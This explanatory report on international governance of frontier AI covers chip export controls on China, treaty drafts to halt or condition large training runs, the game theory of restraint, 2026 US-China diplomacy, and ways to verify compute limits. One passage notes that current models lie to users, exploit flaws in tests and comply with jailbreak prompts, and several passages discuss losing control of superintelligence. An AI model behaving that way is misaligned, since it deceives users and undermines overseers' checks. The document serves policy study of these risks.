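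Critics say the controls will defeat their own purpose by forcing China to build its own chip industry when it would otherwise have been content to buy from abroad. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that China was pushing aggressively to make nearly every part of the semiconductor supply chain at home. Nvidia and AMD argue that selling to China helps American security, and the usual reasoning is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and software.

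Both companies would earn billions from such sales, but the argument still deserves an answer. If China would have kept buying American chips indefinitely, the controls have given up a source of leverage for a temporary advantage. Chemists developed substitutes for CFCs after the Montreal Protocol, which shows that closing a market can stimulate invention.

China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips years before the AI chip controls, which weakens the critics' case. It set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014 and announced ambitious self-sufficiency targets in 2015. Its government also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip when Washington was willing to allow its sale. Continued sales might have left Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers, but they wouldn't have ended the drive for self-sufficiency.

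Chinese factories are not making up for Nvidia's falling share. Huawei can't meet demand because it lacks the best machines and enough memory, shortages the equipment controls were meant to cause. The chip ban gave Chinese companies more reason to replace American suppliers, but the equipment ban took away much of their ability to do so, and so far that effect has been larger.

That could change. Press reports in December 2025 described a Chinese prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet made a working chip. The evidence up to late 2026 suggests that the controls delayed China, probably by months in the quality of models and several years in the production of chips, but it can't show what Chinese industry will look like in 2035. Someone who expects decisive AI systems within a few years should care mostly about the current gap in computing power, while someone who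 expects them in fifteen years should worry more about a self-sufficient rival.

Computing power may also matter less for some uses than either side assumes. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that openly available models need less computing power to deploy, and that Chinese factories can use them to collect industrial data that rivals don't have. Even successful controls on training might not prevent this advantage.

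China has so far held back from retaliating against the November rule with its own export restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

### Slowing a rival

The chip controls were never meant to slow AI as a whole. When the bureau announced the November rule, it committed the United States to spreading American technology around the world for legitimate commercial purposes. Nvidia can sell nearly every advanced chip it can get manufactured, so a chip kept from China usually goes to another buyer. Mint expects American companies to take over much of the capacity in Malaysia that Chinese companies had been renting. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major customer is ByteDance, wants American firms to make up at least 70% of its clients by mid-2027.

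If the danger is that any developer might lose control of a very capable AI, moving chips from ByteDance to an American company does little to reduce it, and could bring it closer if the leading developers are short of chips. The controls would help if the United States used its lead to slow down, because a government can pause with less risk of being overtaken when its rival is further behind. They could also support a treaty that made access to chips depend on joining. But slowing AI itself would also require a government to restrict its own companies' training, which the American chip rules don't do.

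## Treaties proposed for frontier AI

Several draft treaties would require governments to limit domestic AI training. Some would ban the most capable systems, and others would allow them unless auditors found them too dangerous.

### A cap, a halt and a conditional pause

In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote one of the earliest draft treaties, which *International Agreements on AI Safety* cites. Its central rule is a global compute cap, a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of training compute. Members would also test emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and promise to avoid an arms race. The draft leaves enforcement to an international agency that members would still have to negotiate.

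Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, go much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of ASI. Their agreement would halt progress toward ASI until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would apply three rules to new training runs:

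- Below 10²² operations, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the coalition must approve the run and monitor it.
- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.

The run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations described at the start would be six times the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, but nobody could train a new one at that scale. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale is dangerous. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be a far worse mistake than setting it too low.

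Members would also have to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, they would reach the ban after

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

The owner of a small unmonitored cluster therefore couldn't break the ban in a reasonable time, but could pass 10²² operations, the threshold for requiring approval, in 18 days.

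*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same thresholds. It also limits post-training, the further training of a finished model, to 10²³ operations. Any new training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training. Sixteen chips could do 10²³ operations in about six months, so this limit would be much easier to break in secret than the main ban.

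A compute threshold also becomes less restrictive every year if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in four years would match one of about 8 × 10²⁵ today. Their proposed agreement would therefore ban research that advances toward ASI or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work.

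The research ban might be the hardest part to enact in the United States. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying AI research would be a classic "prior restraint", a government order that stops speech before it happens. American courts rarely allow such orders, and a treaty can't override the Constitution.

### Changing the terms and leaving

Scher and colleagues want a small number of states to be able to change the agreement quickly. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs it, and could add others. The companion draft has a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. The head of its technical staff could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the council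 members present and voting approved it. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to approve the change.

Under the companion draft, other countries could tighten or loosen the limits even if both the United States and China objected, and neither is likely to accept that. A council of just those two avoids this problem, but every other country would be expected to obey rules that the two rivals can change.

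The agreement has no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They would also want a consensus that alignment methods will work on artificial superintelligence (ASI), strong controls on misuse, and a cautious, globally monitored project to build ASI.

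The companion draft allows only members to own AI chips that could contribute to ASI if unsupervised, so a state that withdrew would lose legal access to them. This would deter most countries but not necessarily the United States or China, which would be the hardest to cut off. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project elsewhere might consider abandoning the agreement and building ASI themselves.

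### Letting development continue under conditions

A conditional treaty lets developers continue unless an overseer finds a reason to stop them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a compute threshold above which developers would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would oversee the audits. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* explains that the institutes could trigger a pause if they found that the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable.

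This would sacrifice much less than a halt if the models turned out to be safe. But it relies on auditors to recognise a dangerous model in time, and Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. The institutes would also belong to governments, which might pressure them to approve a national champion's models.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an international agency to monitor each country's rules for frontier AI. As an incentive, countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. ICT4Peace (2026) proposes binding rules only for systems above a threshold of compute and capability, and only to prevent loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. Voluntary rules would cover the rest. The proposal is modeled on the banking reform that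 followed the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system and left the others to national regulators.

In November 2026 the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published a two-part proposal in the online journal *Just Security*. The first part, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. The second, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that governments can place verifiable, independently auditable constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. The proposal is closer to a conditional treaty than to a halt, since it regulates how companies build and release their models.

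| Design | What it forbids | What it permits | What it leaves to an international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global compute cap (2023) | Developing systems above an agreed amount of training compute | Development below the cap | Enforcement, by an agency still to be negotiated |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ operations, research toward ASI, unmonitored clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Use of existing models, small runs, approved medium-sized runs | Approving runs, monitoring chips, changing the thresholds |
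| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Development that auditors judge unacceptably risky | Development above the threshold that passes its audits | Overseeing audits and ordering pauses |
| Belfield | Exports of advanced chips to countries without certified rules | Frontier training under certified national rules | Certifying and monitoring those rules |

### The argument for a halt

The case for a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose rests on five premises:

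1. Building ASI with anything like present methods carries a grave danger.
2. Governments can come to share that view.
3. They can see dangerous training wherever it happens.
4. They can stop anyone who does it anyway.
5. They will use the time gained well.

Whether governments could detect dangerous training and stop violators is mostly a technical and military question. The other three premises are matters of judgement, and critics dispute all of them.

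MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Scher and colleagues hold a similar view, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at the top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. Yoshua Bengio, the most cited living scientist, has put the risk at 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put it at 10–25%.

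These figures are opinions about something that has never happened, and most respondents to the survey gave a lower figure. There is better evidence for the narrower claim that present training methods are unreliable. Developers have failed to stop their current models from lying to users, exploiting flaws in tests and complying with prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. This doesn't show how much worse the problem gets as models become more capable.

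Some people building these systems share the worry. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that he could hardly imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Since OpenAI would lose money under strict limits, its support for limits in principle carries some weight.

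OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity threshold would keep its meaning as algorithms improve, unlike one based on compute. But nobody can measure a model's perplexity before training begins, and the score depends on the text examiners choose.

### The price of waiting

How grave the danger has to be depends on what a halt would cost. Suppose that a ten-year halt delays medical advances that would have saved 10 million lives a year, or 100 million in all. With about eight billion people alive, the halt saves more lives than it costs if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than

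100 million ÷ 8 billion = 1.25 percentage points.

By this calculation, someone who puts the danger at 10% and thinks a halt would remove a fifth of it should support a halt, while someone who puts the danger at 1% should oppose a halt even if it would remove the danger entirely. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would favour a halt. It also leaves out any new risks a halt would create. Both sides usually agree that AI could do a great deal of good, but disagree about how large the danger is.

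AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that comparisons with nuclear weapons overemphasise military uses of AI and neglect the prosperity it could bring. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* proposes copying the UN's aviation agency instead, because AI, like flying, is already part of daily life, whereas governments restricted access to nuclear technology from the start. Scher and colleagues would preserve today's benefits by letting people use existing models, and the companion draft lets its council authorise larger training runs for medical technology by a two-thirds vote. Neither measure would recover the benefits of more capable general models, which people expect to speed up research most.

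### When restraint is rational

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. As Martin and Kelly argue, whether agreeing would be rational for each country depends on how dangerous it believes the race to be.

Suppose that winning the race to ASI is worth 10 to a country and losing it is worth 0. If both hold back, each gets 3. A race may also end in a disaster that costs both countries 40, with the same probability whether one of them races or both do. If both race and there is no disaster, each has an even chance of winning. One country's expected payoffs are then:

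| Chance of disaster | Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hold back | 3 | −4 |
| 10% | Race | 5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | Hold back | 3 | −8 |
| 20% | Race | 0 | −4 |

At 10%, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint to a joint race. At 20%, each wants to match the other, whether that means holding back or racing. The switch comes at 14%. Above that, a treaty mainly has to convince each government that its rival is holding back. At 20%, a government should hold back if it is at least 57% sure that its rival is doing so. Below 14%, reassurance isn't enough, and a treaty would also need rewards or penalties.

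Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such a pact would suit governments that fear AI but distrust each other. It would suit a government that isn't very afraid only if the brakes were strong enough to make racing unattractive.

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, but it had nuclear weapons as a substitute. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable at present for both the United States and China. It says that Washington prefers to shield the industry from any regulation, and that Beijing can't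 accept outsiders' access to confidential weights and training processes.

### In their own words

The Trump administration calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, so its officials do not necessarily mean artificial superintelligence (ASI) when they use the term. According to VOA, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He also called it "almost completely good" and said "we have to watch it". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He added that "whoever wins SI wins". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of the race, "We must stay ahead."

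China's public language is closer to that of the treaty drafts. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese state news agency's account that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". But this phrase does not commit China to any particular limit, and a country that is behind in AI has less to lose by calling for restraint.

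Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to use the threat of throttling China's AI progress to encourage a deal in which both countries slow down. Bessent's insistence on staying ahead is hard to reconcile with such a deal. Under the payoffs above, a government that believes the winner takes everything will race unless it also fears winning.

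### Diplomacy in 2026

No government proposed a compute cap or a halt at the main meetings of 2026. The AI summit in New Delhi produced a nonbinding declaration. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) recounts that the G7 countries brought the heads of AI companies into the leaders' meeting at Évian, France, and that in July the UN convened its 193 member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

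According to Regroup Playbook, almost two-thirds of leaders mentioned AI in their speeches at the UN General Assembly in September. Türkiye proposed a UN convention, and Singapore proposed a framework convention, which would set general duties and leave the details to later agreements. Germany and Singapore wanted mandatory testing and incident reporting. Finland and Norway led a declaration that, like the Delhi text, is not a treaty. More than 30 countries backed its position that AI should stay under "human direction, oversight and control" and that governments should explore whether AI needs a new institution.

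CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders of the United States and China agreed later that month to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was to meet by November. The incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not require either country to reduce AI training.

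Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA points out that no written statement from the talks included this, so the understanding does not meet a basic requirement for a treaty. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. The understanding also limits only the use of AI, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition.

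As of 4 December, the G20 summit had not yet met. It was due to take place in Miami on 14–15 December, and Trump said that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) reported that the United States was cutting back the summit's agenda.

The U.S. and Chinese governments' positions overlap most on testing models before release, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. In June Trump ordered federal agencies to design a framework under which American developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The framework is voluntary, but a conditional treaty could build on tests like these much more easily than on a shared wish to stop development.

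### American voters and the Senate

Political will can change, and American voters seem to want more caution than their government does. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want safety rules even if these slow development. In the November 2026 elections, the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate.

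Trump can veto any law, and Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. A treaty also needs the votes of 67 senators, and only a president can ratify it. Wanting to slow AI is also very different from wanting to halt it for decades. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, but Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't certain that even a slowdown's benefits would outweigh its downsides. They recommend that Washington prepare for one in ways that would cost little if the danger proved small.

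### A surrendered lead

Amodei proposed a middle course on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants independent tests, government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Anthropic would have to obey such rules, but it would also benefit if they bound less careful competitors.

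Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, the next developer elsewhere might need a couple of years. They therefore want a global halt, but their estimates also imply that a treaty between the two countries could gain some time before anybody else had to join.

A slowdown may shrink the American lead less than these figures suggest. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies closely. If American companies advance more slowly, Chinese developers have less to copy or steal. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' compute or methods would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it.

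If Chinese developers didn't slow down at all, one 90-day wait would use up nearly half of a six- or seven-month lead, and three in a row would more than erase it. ChinaTalk's argument suggests that this worst case is less likely. But it supports a slowdown rather than a unilateral halt, because a country that keeps advancing, however slowly, will eventually overtake one that has stopped.

### Who decides

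Opponents also fear that a halt would concentrate power. Officials would know where every large cluster was, decide who could train a model and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse, because a private company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. They suggest limiting the abuse by defining the powers narrowly and making several countries share them.

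Whether a halt would reduce the concentration of power overall depends on how likely somebody is to build an ASI that obeys its owners. If that is likely, a halt prevents an extreme concentration of power. If ASI is still far off or would never obey anyone, a halt gives governments new surveillance powers without preventing such a concentration. Fist and colleagues raise a smaller version of this worry, that companies might misuse a new regulator to keep competitors out.

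*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* suggests reconsidering an international monopoly, in which one body would develop advanced AI on behalf of everyone. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a ban that required each country to prove its compliance, but countries might have to give up some sovereignty. It would also matter far more who controlled the body.

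### What the time is for

Scher and colleagues want researchers to use the halt to solve the alignment problem, and political leaders to use it to prepare for unemployment and the misuse of AI. Researchers could keep studying existing models, which already misbehave in ways nobody fully understands. It isn't clear how much this would teach them about systems far more capable than any they were allowed to build.

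Some companies hope to have AI itself do the alignment research, which might make a long halt unnecessary. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be good enough, and that better ones would be more dangerous to create. They allow that the companies' plan could work, but argue that nobody should stake so much on it. A weakness of their own plan is that the conditions for lifting the halt are matters of opinion. A government that wanted to leave could claim they had been met, while a coalition that never wanted ASI could deny it indefinitely.

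A further objection is that progress would accumulate during a halt and be released all at once when it ended. Something similar happened with nuclear tests. After the moratorium that began in 1958, the Soviet Union carried out dozens of tests within about two months in the autumn of 1961, including the largest nuclear explosion ever.

Suppose that training compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that their combined effect grows twelvefold. If a five-year halt stopped large training runs but left research alone, algorithms would become 3⁵ = 243 times as efficient. That equals

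ln 243 / ln 12 ≈ 2.2 years

of normal progress, which developers could realise almost as soon as the halt ended. The halt would still have delayed them by 2.8 years, but they would then advance much faster than before, just when caution mattered most. If limits on research held the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.2, only about four months of progress would pile up. The objection is therefore much stronger against a simple compute cap than against the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, although their agreement would let factories go on making chips, which would pile up too.

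Members could also end the halt gradually, by raising the threshold a little each year and stopping if a new model proved dangerous. This would require the same monitoring as the halt itself, so it would not work if the halt had ended because a member withdrew.

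## Checking compliance with a limit on AI training

A treaty that limits training compute works only if someone notices violations. A verifier must determine where the AI chips are, what they are doing, and whether any training run exceeds the limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking what a state declares and checking that it has left nothing out. The second is much harder, as it is with nuclear material.

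### What 1,000 hidden chips could do

The size of a training run follows from

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a developer actually gets, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Suppose that a state hides 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would have cost about $31 million in 2025. Each has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform

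1,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Whether a training run would break a treaty depends on the limit in the draft. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that would ban training above a fixed number of operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10²⁵, and Aguirre at 10²⁷, as do Miotti and colleagues. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the training compute of several well-known models, though the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are estimates made outside OpenAI.

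| Limit or model | Operations | Size of the hidden run in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest proposed ban | 10²⁴ | Three times as large |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban | 10²⁵ | Just under a third |
| Loosest proposed bans | 10²⁷ | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About the same |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | About a seventh |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | About a twelfth |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | About 5% |

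The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, so the largest runs of 2026 were probably bigger than GPT-5's. The hidden cluster therefore couldn't produce a frontier model in 90 days, but it would exceed the strictest limit after 29 days. It would need about 80 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. A high limit is much easier to verify, but it also permits far larger training runs.

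A larger cluster is easier to find but needs less time to train a model. With 10,000 chips a developer would pass 10²⁴ operations in three days, and with 100,000 in seven hours, so monthly inspections would come too late. Daley argues that a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model, so he wants monitoring to continue during training.

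### Counting chips

The simplest way to locate chips is to have every owner list them in a registry and have inspectors check a random sample. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set up such a registry in less than a year. If a state declares a million chips and has secretly moved 1,000 of them, inspectors who look for 3,000 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This check does not detect chips that the state never declared.

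Factory records can fill part of this gap. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory to the data centre. Chips made before the treaty are the bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might stay unaccounted for, enough for a thousand clusters like the one above. Inspectors who know which company owns a chip may also not know which building it is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the chips.

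Chips could also report their location. A server would send a chip a request and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret signing key could use it to reply from a different chip. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought a secure version was at least two years away.

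### Satellites and electricity meters

Satellites can find large undeclared data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for such a small building. In a test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Smaller sites are harder to identify because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

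Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw 10 megawatts around the clock, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as 100 chips. Intelligence agencies may do better than these public studies suggest, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret buildings.

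Inspectors can learn more from electricity use at a site they already know about. Most of the drafts would let people keep using existing models, so a verifier must be able to tell training from inference (running a finished model), as *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out. During training, power use rises and falls about once a second, as all the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power.

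*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a data centre's main supply could pick up this rhythm. In simulations, five minutes of readings revealed at least 96% of the runs that operators didn't try to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still revealed at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also meant that the operator needed 93–267% more compute to get an equally good model. The 3 × 10²⁴ operations in the example would then achieve only as much as 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁴ undisguised ones.

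These results are promising but preliminary. The readings came from a computer model of a data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm also sets off the alarm. The simulated run used nine-tenths of the site's peak AI power, so a small run inside a large data centre might be much harder to notice. The full-day test had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would mean about one false alarm a day across a thousand sites that comply with the limit.

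A sensor closer to the chip can do better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues doubt that verifiers would often get such close access under a realistic agreement.

### Inspectors inside the data centre

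Inspectors would need no new technology to enter declared data centres, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet, provided that governments want the agreement enough to allow it.

Koopmanschap and Barten also like the idea of restricting the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely with one another but have only a very slow link to everything else. The link would be fast enough to send out written answers but too slow for the constant updates that a large training run needs. Inspectors would have to see the hardware but not the owner's code. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that if the inspectors still had doubts, the owner could switch the chips off and the inspectors could check that the chips stayed off.

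### Logs and signed reports

The owner of a data centre can also record every job and the chip-hours it took, so that the verifier can check that too few hours are left over for a forbidden run. The records have to be very accurate. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, and the run in the example needs 2.16 million, so an error of 1% would be enough to hide it. Baker and colleagues expect that measurements from outside the chips will often be less precise than this, and will work best where a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable.

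The verifier also needs to know that the log is accurate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a method in which the developer regularly saves copies of the model during training. The verifier then picks a few of these copies at random, repeats the training that followed each one, and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. This requires computers that both governments trust, because the developer has to hand over secret code and data. Scher and Thiergart call such computers "a tall order".

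A chip could instead sign a record of what it has run. This might eventually be the most precise method, but Baker and colleagues doubt that today's AI chips are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection of an Intel security module that had a high official certification. Replacing four million insecure AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Several researchers therefore suggest putting the security in a separate device. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one that records the data entering and leaving a cluster, but gives only a schematic design. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a simple tamper-proof device that reports a chip's location would take one to two years to develop, and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

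### People who would know

Training a leading model takes many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues think governments could soon set up programmes that let such employees report violations anonymously, meet inspectors regularly and receive rewards. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret run within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 94%, compared with 26% for a team of 30.

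But a police state can make each person's chance of blowing the whistle far lower than 1%, as the long secrecy of the Soviet biological weapons programme suggests. Protecting whistleblowers and their families, including giving them a safe way out of the country, probably matters more than the size of the team. Teams may also shrink as AI takes over more of the research.

Human sources matter most for a ban on research, because an experiment with a new algorithm may need few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban, some aimed at secret projects and others at organisations that a state has declared.

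The methods a treaty could use soonest require either access to buildings or people willing to talk. Most methods designed to protect the owner's secrets still need years of work.

| Method | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Most sites below about 10 megawatts |
| Registry, spot checks and cameras | Feasible within about a year | Chips that nobody declared |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Feasible soon | Small, loyal or frightened teams |
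| Meter on the main power supply | Tested in simulation | Undeclared sites; possibly small runs at large ones |
| Re-running logged work | Needs research and trusted computers | Computing left out of the log |
| Reports signed by secure hardware | Needs years of development | Existing chips without the hardware |

### What a compute limit misses

Even perfect verification would show only that nobody had used more than the permitted number of operations to train an AI model. Whether staying within that limit prevents dangerous AI depends on how closely a model's danger is related to the amount of computation used to train it.

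Better algorithms weaken the connection between compute and performance. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that they reduce the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the requirement halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 6.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets a median factor of about ten a year by comparing individual models, but warns that this method is quite unreliable.

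If the yearly factor is *g*, a run at a fixed limit *L* will in *t* years produce a model that would take *L* × *gᵗ* operations today. For a limit of 10²⁴, the erosion looks like this:

| Years from now | Today's equivalent of a run at the limit, *g* = 3 | Today's equivalent, *g* = 6 | H100s needed to match today's 10²⁴ run in 90 days, *g* = 3 | H100s needed, *g* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 325 | 325 |
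| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 108 | 54 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 36 | 9 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 12 | 2 |

Lowering the limit every year would keep the permitted capability constant, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 chips on unmonitored clusters. That limit would fall below one chip after two and a half years if it were cut to a third each year, or after a year and a half if it were cut to a sixth. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they aren't sure anybody could monitor those.

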